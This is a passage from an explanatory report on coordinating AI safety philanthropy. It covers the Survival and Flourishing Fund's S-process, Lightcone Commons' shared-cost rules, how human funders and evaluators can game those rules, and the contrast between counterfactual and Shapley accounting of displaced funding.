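When funders share the bill this way, the first to act no longer has to pay all of it. If B enters the round early, the software at first assigns B the full $150,000, but B's share falls to $83,333 when A joins. The final split would be the same if A had joined first, so neither gains by waiting for the other.

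The second problem is that a donor usually can't see where displaced money goes. Here B can see what A would fund next before committing money. If A would spend the savings on a project that B considers harmful, B can reconsider, although Lightcone Commons gives no funder a veto over another's grants.

### Early grants that get their money back

A project that runs out of money in March can't wait for a decision in October. SFF deals with this through speculation grants, which its advisers can make at any time during the year. If the main round's recommendation is later larger than the early grant, the project gets the difference. If it is smaller, the project keeps the whole early grant.

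In 2024 the Center for AI Safety Action Fund had already received $1.12 million when the round's evaluators recommended $1.621 million, so the fund was due another $501,000. A lab at the Australian National University had received $480,000 and kept all of it, although the evaluators recommended only $32,000.

Speculation grants that year totaled about $4.84 million, of which $3.99 million counted toward later recommendations. If the evaluators would have recommended the same amounts anyway, about 82 percent of the early money affected only the timing of payments. Earlier payment can still matter a great deal to a group that would otherwise have closed. The other $0.85 million was additional, and more than half of it went to the Australian lab.

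Lightcone Commons applies the idea to several funders. A funder can give a trusted person, called a direct grantor, a budget for immediate grants. If the grantor gives a project $10,000, the first $10,000 that the next round assigns to that project goes back into the grantor's budget.

This addresses the complaint about Open Philanthropy subtracting SFF's $200,000, which saved money for only one of the two funders. Suppose that two funders with budgets of $10 million and $5 million both want a project to have $600,000, and the larger funder's grantor has already given the project $200,000. In the round, the larger funder pays $400,000 and the smaller one pays $200,000. Of that $600,000, $200,000 repays the grantor and the project receives the remaining $400,000. The larger funder ends up paying $400,000, the same as if it had waited for the round.

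The grantor still takes a risk, because nobody has to repay the early grant if the round assigns the project nothing. The platform encourages funders to refund part of the grant when a project narrowly misses the cut, and to give bigger budgets to grantors whose early choices turn out well. Grantors therefore have a reason to back projects that others will probably like, which may not be the unusual ones that most need an early supporter.

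Habryka told Chen that SFF had blocked speculation grants to advocacy organizations in its 2026 round, affecting about 25 groups that had been counting on the money. He guessed that this delayed between $3 million and $10 million in funding. He gave the block as one of his main reasons for starting a new platform, Lightcone Commons, so he has a stake in how SFF compares with it. SFF also normally requires a speculation grant before it will consider an application in the main round, though evaluators can make exceptions. Lightcone Commons dropped that requirement.

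### Why Habryka wants funders to move last

A wealthy person who starts a foundation usually has to hire staff and trust them with a lot of money before seeing any grants. Habryka thinks that few people would sensibly trust a stranger that much, and that many rich donors give the job to relatives or old friends instead. In the S-process, the evaluators finish their rankings first. The funder then reads their reasoning, decides whom to trust, and finally sets a budget.

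The software simulates the effect of each possible budget, so a funder considering an extra $1 million can see which grants it would add and how much of it would only replace other funders' money. Most donors have to guess f before they give, but this funder can get it from the simulation. A funder disappointed by the evaluators' work can cut a planned $2 million to $200,000 or leave the process.

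Letting funders go last could bring back the giver's dilemma, since a funder could withdraw after seeing that others were ready to pay. The closing rules make this harder. According to *Lightcone Commons*, when one funder changes a budget or ranking, all the others can respond, and the round ends only when everyone has approved their final grants. If the changes keep repeating, Habryka will arrange a compromise or remove someone. After approval, funders have two months to pay, and the platform permanently bars anyone who doesn't.

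Moving last is a weaker check on evaluators who game their rankings. Habryka suggests that a funder who doesn't already trust any of the evaluators should spend about 10 hours reading their work and watching their debates. That is probably enough time to form an opinion of an evaluator's judgment, but it may not be enough to notice that a good project is missing from a list.

### The first round of Lightcone Commons

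Habryka expected the first round to distribute $15 million to $25 million. The tentative contributions at launch were:

| Funder | Amount |
|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | $10M, if others gave $10M |
| Dustin Moskovitz | About $5M |
| Anonymous donor | At least $3M |
| Second anonymous donor | At least $2M |
| Long-Term Future Fund, since closed | About $2M |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | About $2M |
| Two smaller donors | About $0.3M |

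Tallinn's condition made some of these contributions more valuable than others. Together, the other donors offered about $14.3 million, above the $10 million he required. Without Moskovitz, they would have offered about $9.3 million, and Tallinn might not have contributed. No other donor on the list offered enough to make that difference alone. Moskovitz's $5 million may therefore have attracted $10 million to the round, which would make f equal to −2.

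The gain is smaller than it looks, because Tallinn would probably have given the $10 million to similar projects through SFF. Each of Moskovitz's dollars brought two of Tallinn's into the round. If a dollar in the round is worth 10 and a dollar of Tallinn's other giving is worth 9, each of Moskovitz's dollars was worth 3 × 10 − 2 × 9 = 12. The condition added nothing to the value of a donation made after the other donors had passed $10 million.

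Applications closed on August 23, 2026, and Habryka promised results by October 23. Lightcone Commons' *An end-to-end platform for ambitious philanthropy* confirms that the first round's grants are decided. The next results are due in January 2027, and Habryka hopes to move from quarterly rounds to monthly ones.

Lightcone could produce a measurement the field lacks by using the stored rankings to rerun the round without Moskovitz's budget. The rerun would show how much each project would have lost and which grants would have disappeared. That would give f for his money directly, without comparing winners and losers as researchers did with Britain's lottery grants. The calculation would leave out funders outside the round, who might also have reacted to the grants. It would also be only as accurate as the rankings, since an evaluator who had hidden a favorite project would make f look lower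 than it was.

The platform makes overlaps easier to see by collecting applications from several sources. It imported recent applications from the Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund and grantmaking.ai. Applications to a separate fund sponsored by the nonprofit Ought also enter the standard round (Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*). Funders pay a fee of 5 percent on top of their grants, of which 2 percent goes to the evaluators. Large funders get a discount.

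Lightcone Commons also dropped the special weight that SFF's software gives to matching pledges. Evaluators have to judge for themselves whether a match would bring in new money.

### How to pay less than your share

The proportional rule removes the advantage of entering late, but a participant can still gain by hiding what they want. Suppose two evaluators direct $1 million each and both think a lab seeking $600,000 is the best project available. If both rank it first, each pays $300,000 and has $700,000 left for other projects. If one leaves it off their list, the other pays the full $600,000, and the evaluator who left it off has the whole $1 million for other projects they favor, but if both leave it off, the lab gets nothing.

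In a possible example from the 2024 round, Zvi Mowshowitz held back from METR because he expected it to find other support. His group of three evaluators recommended $3.29 million in total, including $2,000 for METR, while SFF's main group recommended $166,000 for METR. These figures show how little of a well-known organization's budget may come from evaluators who expect others to pay. Mowshowitz explained his reasons publicly, and the other two evaluators may simply have rated METR lower, so this isn't proof that anyone was gaming the process.

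On Lightcone Commons, all funders and evaluators can see one another's rankings by default. An evaluator who praises a lab in a debate and then leaves it out of their ranking will look suspicious, and may lose funders' trust and the fees that come with it. However, the funder who is supposed to punish this benefits from it, because when the evaluator leaves out a lab that others will fund, more of that funder's money goes to projects that only the evaluator would have chosen. The funder will therefore punish the evaluator only if they care about treating the other funders fairly, or about how those funders will behave in the next round.

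Funders can also reduce their shares by bringing less money to the shared process. Suppose A has $10 million, B has $5 million, and both want to fund the same $6 million of projects. If A brings everything, A pays $4 million and B pays $2 million. If A brings only $5 million and keeps the rest out, they pay $3 million each. A then has $7 million left for its own favorites instead of $6 million.

This can happen without a funder intending it. With Tallinn's tentative $10 million and Moskovitz's $5 million in the first round, Tallinn would have paid two-thirds of the bill for any project that only the two of them wanted. But most of Moskovitz's AI safety giving goes through Coefficient Giving's much larger budget. If the platform counted all of that money, Moskovitz would pay nearly the whole bill. Lightcone Commons admits that the proportional split is imperfect but calls it "good enough".

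The last option is to stay out. In the first example, B could leave the round, let A pay $100,000 for the project, and then give it the missing $50,000 directly. The project would still get $150,000, but B would spend $33,333 less and avoid the fee. SFF explicitly lets its funders make grants outside the process, including ones based on what they learn from it. By Manifund's estimates, Lightcone Commons will handle only about 2.4 percent of what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026. Its rules don't prevent an outside funder from reducing its own grant to a project by the amount Lightcone Commons gives.

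### What formal rules can guarantee

Economists and computer scientists have studied whether a better rule could ensure that donors do best by reporting their preferences honestly. *Balanced Donor Coordination* (2023), by Felix Brandt and colleagues, presents such a rule for donors with Leontief preferences, meaning they want their projects funded in fixed proportions. For example, a donor might want equal amounts for technical research and policy work, and see no value in extra money for one unless the other receives as much.

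Suppose donors A and B have $1 million each. A wants equal amounts for projects X and Y, and B wants equal amounts for Y and Z. If each ignores the other, Y gets $1 million and X and Z get $500,000 each, so half of Y's money is useless to the donors. Brandt and colleagues' rule gives every project about $667,000.

| | Project X | Project Y | Project Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor A pays | $667,000 | $333,000 | $0 |
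| Donor B pays | $0 | $333,000 | $667,000 |
| Total | $667,000 | $667,000 | $667,000 |

Because B gives Y $333,000, A gives Y $167,000 less than it would have given alone, so f is 0.5. Both donors are still better off, since each supports two projects that now receive $667,000 apiece instead of $500,000.

The rule is efficient, meaning that no other division of the money would make one donor better off without making another worse off. It is also strategyproof, so nobody can gain by misreporting their preferences, even as part of a group. If A pretended to care only about X, A's whole $1 million would go there and B would split the other $1 million between Y and Z. Y would then receive $500,000 instead of $667,000, which is worse for A. Under the rule's division, no group of donors would want to move its own contributions. A larger contribution also never reduces what any project receives.

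Few AI safety funders have preferences like these. Most would still see some value in another dollar for a good lab even if policy work were short of money. When money for one project can make up for a shortfall in another, a donor may gain by leaving out a project that others will fund, as the evaluator did with the lab.

An earlier paper on this problem by Florian Brandl, Brandt and colleagues, *Distribution Rules Under Dichotomous Preferences* (2021), considers donors who either approve of a project or don't, and who care only about how much money goes to projects they approve of. It proves that no rule can be efficient and strategyproof while also guaranteeing each donor that at least one approved project gets something. The proof relies on a computer search and covers 386 combinations of preferences.

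That result applies to any process that accepts the kind of rankings SFF and Lightcone Commons use, because an evaluator can enter the same constant value for every approved project and zero for the rest. The S-process provides the third guarantee, since it always spends a funder's money on something the funder wants, so no improvement to Lightcone's software can make it provide both of the others.

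The limits are stricter if donors can assign any constant value per dollar to each project. An earlier theorem by Aanund Hylland implies that, with three or more projects, a rule that is both efficient and strategyproof must follow the wishes of a single donor. For these preferences, Brandl, Brandt and colleagues proposed a different rule in *Funding Public Projects* (2022). It chooses the division of money that maximizes the product of the donors' benefits, weighted by their contributions. The result is efficient and spends each donor's money only on projects the donor finds acceptable, but donors can sometimes gain by misreporting what they want.

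Even the rule for fixed proportions protects only the money given through the process. If A stays out, B puts $500,000 into Y and $500,000 into Z. A can then give $750,000 to X and $250,000 to Y, so that X and Y each have $750,000 instead of the $667,000 they would have had if A had joined. A is better off, while B does no better than the $500,000 per project it could have had alone.

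## Displaced funding under counterfactual and Shapley accounting

Two funders who have settled how to share a lab's costs can still disagree about how much good each has done. Under counterfactual accounting, a funder's credit is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that funder. Under Shapley accounting, the funders' credits add up to the total value they achieved together. The two methods can give very different figures for a grant that displaced another funder's money.

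The mathematician Lloyd Shapley, in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (1967), described the Shapley value as a participant's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random." It is the average amount the participant adds on joining, taken over every order in which the participants could join.

### The calculation for two funders

Funder A could join before funder B or after. If A joins first, it adds whatever it can achieve alone. If A joins after B, it adds the difference between what both achieve and what B achieves alone. A's Shapley value is therefore:

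½ × (what A achieves alone) + ½ × (what both achieve − what B achieves alone)

The second bracket on its own is A's counterfactual value.

Suppose A and B each have $1 million. Project X is worth 10, project Y is worth 4, and each costs $1 million. Either funder alone would pay for X, and together they pay for both, for a total value of 14. Without A, B would have funded X and nobody would have funded Y, so A's counterfactual value is 14 − 10 = 4. A's Shapley value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 4 = 7. B's figures are the same. The Shapley values add up to 14 but the counterfactual values to only 8, so neither funder gets credit for the other 6 units.

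A's counterfactual impact is 4 whichever funder paid for X. If A paid for X, its grant moved B's money from X to Y, and the displacement formula gives the value of Y, which is 4. If A paid for Y, it displaced nothing and added 4 directly.

When a project needs both funders, their counterfactual values add up to more than the project is worth. Suppose a project worth 10 costs $2 million, a cap limits each funder to half the cost, and neither funder has another use for the money. Without A the project fails, so A's counterfactual value is 10. The same is true of B, so the total is 20, twice the project's worth. Each funder's Shapley value is ½ × 0 + ½ × 10 = 5.

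There is a simple link to the displacement rate, f. If A would give to the same grantee with or without B, and each of its dollars would do g units of good there, the Shapley value of a dollar from A is:

g − ½ × f × (g − n)

Counterfactual accounting subtracts the full adjustment for displacement, f × (g − n), while Shapley accounting with two funders subtracts half of it. Under Shapley accounting, GiveWell's 43 percent deduction for malaria medicine in Burkina Faso would fall to about 21 percent if the two funders that might have replaced its money counted as one participant.

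The gap widens as more funders join. If a third funder with $1 million joins X and Y and pays for a project worth 1, the total value is 15. Each funder's counterfactual value is then 1 and its Shapley value is 5. When funders are interchangeable, the Shapley value is the average value of the projects they fund, and the counterfactual value is that of the least valuable one.

### Double counting among funders

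Grantees and funders often report everything that wouldn't have happened without them. *The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* gives the example of a donor who learns about effective giving from Giving What We Can, then gives $1 million to charities recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators. If the donor and both organizations were all necessary, each has a counterfactual value of $1 million, although the recommended charities received only $1 million in total.

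The essay argues that the figures are consistent because each compares the real world with a different alternative, either one without the donor or one without one of the two organizations. Adding them up is a mistake. The total that all three achieved together is the difference between the real world and one in which none of them acted, which is $1 million.

GiveWell's *Leverage in charity* (2011) gives an extreme example of double counting, in which a charity asks 50 million donors for $1 each, on the condition that all the others give too. Every donor could then claim leverage of 50 million to one, though each one's Shapley value would be $1. GiveWell also suspected that the larger the leverage a donor claims, the more likely it is that someone else is leveraging that donor. For example, a funder that has already paid 90 percent of a project's cost might well have paid the rest without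 the donor.

Double counting can hide a loss. Suppose three organizations each spend $400,000 on recruiting a new AI safety donor who gives $1 million, and the donor would have given nothing if any of the three had not taken part. Each organization can truthfully report that it raised $2.50 for every dollar it spent, but together they spent $1.2 million to raise $1 million. If the donor isn't counted as a participant, Shapley accounting divides the gift equally among the three and credits each with $333,333, which is less than the $400,000 it spent.

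Displacement causes counterfactual accounting to assign too little credit. Sempere's *Shapley values* gives the example of Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz, who invented calculus independently at about the same time. Each would have invented it without the other, so each has a counterfactual value of zero. Their Shapley values are each half of the total.

Sempere then applied the method to two funding cases from the essay on agents acting in concert. In the funging case, the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) spends $1 million on nets. If AMF had not spent this money, DFID, then the British government's aid department, would have spent $500,000 on nets. DFID instead spends that $500,000 on something half as valuable or, in a variant, has no other use for it. In the leverage case, AMF's $1 million leads the Gates Foundation to move $400,000 to nets from something half as valuable. The table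 measures value in dollars' worth of nets.

| Case | Total value | Counterfactual values | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFID spends its money elsewhere | $1,250,000 | AMF $750,000; DFID $250,000 | AMF $875,000; DFID $375,000 |
| DFID has no other use for its money | $1,000,000 | AMF $500,000; DFID $0 | AMF $750,000; DFID $250,000 |
| Gates Foundation moves money to nets | $1,400,000 | AMF $1,200,000; Gates $400,000 | AMF $1,100,000; Gates $300,000 |

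Only the Shapley values add up to the total in every row. Sempere also liked that they treat equivalent funders equally and ignore who gave first. Under this method, donors gain no extra credit by waiting for someone else to pay half of a project, then paying the rest and claiming the whole result, so they have one less reason to hold back.

The middle row is harder to accept, because DFID receives $250,000 of credit for nets it was ready to buy but didn't. Crediting funders for what they would have done gives them a reason to exaggerate it. In the X and Y example, suppose B would have funded Y whether or not A existed. A's Shapley value is then 10 and B's is 4. If B falsely convinces everyone that it would have paid for X, both values become 7, so B gains 3 at A's expense. Under counterfactual accounting, the same claim would cut A's value from 10 to 4 but leave B's at 4. Outsiders can rarely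 check such claims in AI safety.

### Choosing between grants

Assigning credit for past grants is different from deciding which grant to make next. Suppose A discovers project W, which costs $1 million, is worth 6, and is unknown to B. If B funds X, the total is 16 if A funds W and 14 if A funds Y.

A donor who compares W's value of 6 with the earlier Shapley value of 7 might reject W. That would lose 2 units, because the correct comparison is with the earlier counterfactual value of 4. The Shapley value is too high for this comparison because it includes some credit for X, which B will fund anyway.

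A defender of Shapley values can answer that the 7 was calculated for a game without W. With W included, either funder alone would pay for X, so each achieves 10 alone and they achieve 16 together. Each funder's Shapley value is then ½ × 10 + ½ × 6 = 8. Since 8 is more than 7, A should choose W after all.

This always works if the new plan doesn't change what each funder would achieve alone. A's counterfactual value then rises by the full amount the plan adds to the total, and its Shapley value rises by half that amount, so both methods rank the plans in the same order. But A needed both totals, 16 and 14, to do the calculation, and could have picked the plan with the larger total without it.

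The new figure of 8 also depends on A switching to X if B disappeared. If A were committed to W regardless, it would achieve only 6 alone, and the Shapley values would be 6 for A and 10 for B, even though both funders make the same grants in either case. A donor maximizing its own Shapley value could again reject W, since 6 is less than 7.

Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, had already argued against a simpler way of dividing credit, the "share-of-the-total" view, which gives each participant a fixed fraction of the result. In one case, four people standing on a platform can lift 100 trapped miners to safety. A rescuer can be one of the four or can go elsewhere and save 10 other people, in which case a fifth person will take the empty place. Under the share-of-the-total view, a rescuer who joins gets credit for 25 lives, so joining looks better than saving 10. But the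 miners survive either way, and if the rescuer joins, the other 10 people die. The fifth person is like a funder whose money is displaced when the rescuer joins.

The philosopher Toby Ord suggested that Shapley values might fail on some of Parfit's cases too. Sempere (2020) replied in *Shapley Values II* that they give the right answer here if all five potential rescuers are participants. The rescuer's Shapley value is 28 lives if they go elsewhere and 26 if they join. The difference of 2 is a fifth of the 10 extra lives, just as A's gain from W was half of the 2 extra units.

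In the original essay, Sempere made a stronger claim, that funders who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together do as much good as possible. The informal argument was that money would go first to the projects with the highest Shapley value per dollar. This can fail if funders score projects one at a time. Suppose funders A and B can each pay for either project X, worth 10, or project Y, worth 4. Each project is worth the same whether one or both pay for it, so each funder's Shapley value is 5 for X and 2 for Y. Both funders then choose X, for a total of 10, when funding one project each would have produced 14. They can avoid this by scoring a joint plan in which one funds X and the other funds Y, but to do that they must already have agreed on the plan.

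### Funders who react to one another

Sempere's best argument against using counterfactual values for decisions comes from a comment on the essay about agents acting in concert. Two donors have $1,000 each. Project P costs $2,000 and is worth 15 units. Projects Q and R cost $1,000 each and are worth 10 units each. If both donors give to P, each has a counterfactual value of 15. If one funds Q and the other funds R, each has a counterfactual value of only 10. Donors who choose the option with the higher counterfactual value will fund P and produce 15 units in total, when they could have produced 20 by funding Q and R.

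One reply in the same discussion was that donors who calculate properly won't make this mistake, because a donor who can persuade the other to leave P too should count the 5 units this adds as part of their own impact. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026) makes a similar argument about four rescuers who can save 100 people together or 50 each on their own. If one rescuer leaving would lead the rest to leave too, leaving saves 200 people and joining saves 100. The essay concludes that the counterfactual view recommends joining only when the others will join regardless, and that joining is then correct.

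That is good advice for one donor, but two donors who both follow it can miss the best outcome. Suppose they can't talk, and each expects the other to give to P. Each correctly reasons that moving their own $1,000 to Q would leave P unfinished and reduce the total from 15 to 10, so both give to P. Parfit allowed for something like this, holding that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm, even if it makes no difference by itself.

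Ord's answer, which Sempere quotes at length, was to treat settled decisions as part of the background and use Shapley values only among people who are still deciding. If the other donor has paid $1,000 toward P and can't take it back, the choice is between 15 units from completing P and 10 from funding Q. A donor who compared P's Shapley share of 7.5 with Q's 10 would fund Q and produce 5 fewer units. Ord would also treat a decision as settled if the other donor hadn't yet given but was certain to support P for family reasons.

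Sempere objected that this rewards whoever commits first. If Ord will always complete a half-funded project, another donor can direct $1,000 of Ord's money to a pet cause by putting in $1,000 first. Sempere attributed the disagreement to decision theory. Ord seemed to consider only what a choice would cause, whereas Sempere preferred theories that also consider how a donor's way of choosing affects people who can predict it.

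The forum user Davidmanheim (2023) argued in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* that funders in the effective altruism movement have become big enough for others to plan around. These funders therefore can't assume that they give last, and need to predict how others will respond. Even a funder that does give last this year will face the same funders next year, and they will have learned from what it did.

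Davidmanheim's example was GiveWell, which discounts a grant when the Global Fund or the US President's Malaria Initiative might otherwise have paid. GiveWell's *Revisiting leverage* (2018) had defended this practice as the best reflection of a charity's true impact. The discount is right for a single grant if GiveWell has correctly estimated how the other funders would react. But if all three funders discounted the same program because one of the others might pay for it, all three could pass it over, as in the giver's dilemma.

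A commenter on Davidmanheim's post showed that Shapley values can cause the opposite problem, too much money for one project. In the example, three groups can each attempt the same project. Each attempt costs 2 and has an independent 50 percent chance of success. Success is worth 8 in total, however many groups succeed.

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected value minus cost |
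|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2 |
| 2 | 75% | 2 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 1 |

If all three groups go ahead, they produce 1 unit of net value between them, and each has a Shapley value of one-third. A group that joins whenever its Shapley value is positive will therefore join, even though the third attempt adds only 1 unit of expected value and costs 2. Three funders that each back a lab working on the same safety problem could make this mistake. Before funding a third lab, they would do better to ask what it adds to the other two. The commenter advised that they talk to each other.

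In the same thread, another critic argued that Shapley values can't help anyone decide what to fund, except indirectly as a way to judge track records. Davidmanheim eventually agreed that they were the wrong tool and edited the post, but didn't accept that funders should just "model counterfactuals better", because that advice leaves out how they should cooperate.

Funders who react to one another need to agree on a rule for sharing costs before anyone commits, such as the proportional split on Lightcone Commons. Shapley values could be another such rule. Sempere applied them to the donor who wanted the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative to receive more money than GiveWell wanted it to. The donor and GiveWell each keep credit for what they could have achieved alone, and they divide the gain from cooperating equally.

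Suppose GiveWell could achieve 60 units alone and 70 with the donor. If the donor would have achieved nothing without GiveWell's research, the gain from cooperating is 10 and the donor's share is half of that, or 5. If the donor could have achieved 4 units alone, the gain is 6 and the donor gets 4 + 3 = 7. Sempere found that the equal split matches GiveWell's actual compromise only if the donor had no worthwhile alternative. If the donor had one, GiveWell's terms were too harsh.

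### Who counts as a participant

Ord's distinction between live and settled decisions also affects how much credit a funder gets. In the X and Y example, suppose A treats B's behavior as settled. A is then the only participant, and the starting point is the 10 units that B would have produced anyway. With one participant, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual value, so A's credit falls from 7 to 4. The same treatment reduces AMF's credit in the first DFID case from $875,000 to $750,000. If a project worth 10 needs two funders and B has already made a binding pledge, A's credit rises from 5 to 10.

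Even if B isn't on the list of participants, the calculation still has to include B's reaction. Otherwise, A would claim the full 10 units even though B would have funded X.

A donor of $5,000 can't change how Coefficient Giving makes grants, so that donor can reasonably take Coefficient's policy as given and use the counterfactual value. A donor negotiating with Coefficient over $50 million has more reason to count it as a participant in a Shapley calculation, at least until they reach an agreement. After that, each has a commitment from the other, and any further money should go wherever it adds the most.

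Credit also depends on whether one counts people, organizations or funds. Sempere acknowledged that participants can change their combined Shapley value by merging or splitting up. Dustin Moskovitz gives mainly through Good Ventures, but in 2026 he also contributed to the main round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has mostly given away Jaan Tallinn's money. Suppose a project worth 12 needs money from Tallinn and from both of Moskovitz's budgets. If each person counts as one participant, each gets 6. If Moskovitz's budgets count separately, each of the three participants gets 4, so Moskovitz gets 8 in total and Tallinn gets 4, even though the grants are the same.

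Splitting can also lower a funder's total Shapley value. In the X and Y example, suppose A divides its $1 million equally between two funds, so that neither can pay for a project by itself. Each fund then has a Shapley value of 3, for a total of 6, compared with 7 for A as a single funder.

Counting more participants makes each one look less cost-effective. In an invented example from Sempere's first essay, a charity spends $100,000 on reminders that lead another 500,000 people in an Indian state to get vaccinated. Treating the government as one participant gives the charity half of the credit, at a cost of $0.40 per vaccination. Treating it as ten agencies, all of them necessary, gives the charity one-eleventh of the credit and raises its cost to $2.20. An AI safety funder that includes the grantee, the evaluator and the researchers' former mentors in its calculation will look worse than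 one that includes only funders. Anyone comparing the two would need to recalculate both figures with the same participants.

Finally, the calculation requires everyone to agree on what the projects are worth, and funders often disagree about the value of the next use of displaced money. If A values Y at 4 and B values it at 9, A thinks they have produced 14 units and deserve credit for 7 each, while B thinks they have produced 19 and deserve credit for 9.5 each.

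The disagreement matters most when A thinks the next use is harmful. Suppose A funds X, B moves its money to Y, and A values Y at −5. By A's values the total is 5. If A had kept its money, B would have funded X and the total would have been 10, so A's counterfactual value is −5. Its Shapley value is ½ × 10 + ½ × (−5) = 2.5. This is positive only because it includes the 10 that A would have added if B hadn't existed. Since B does exist, A would have done better to keep its money.
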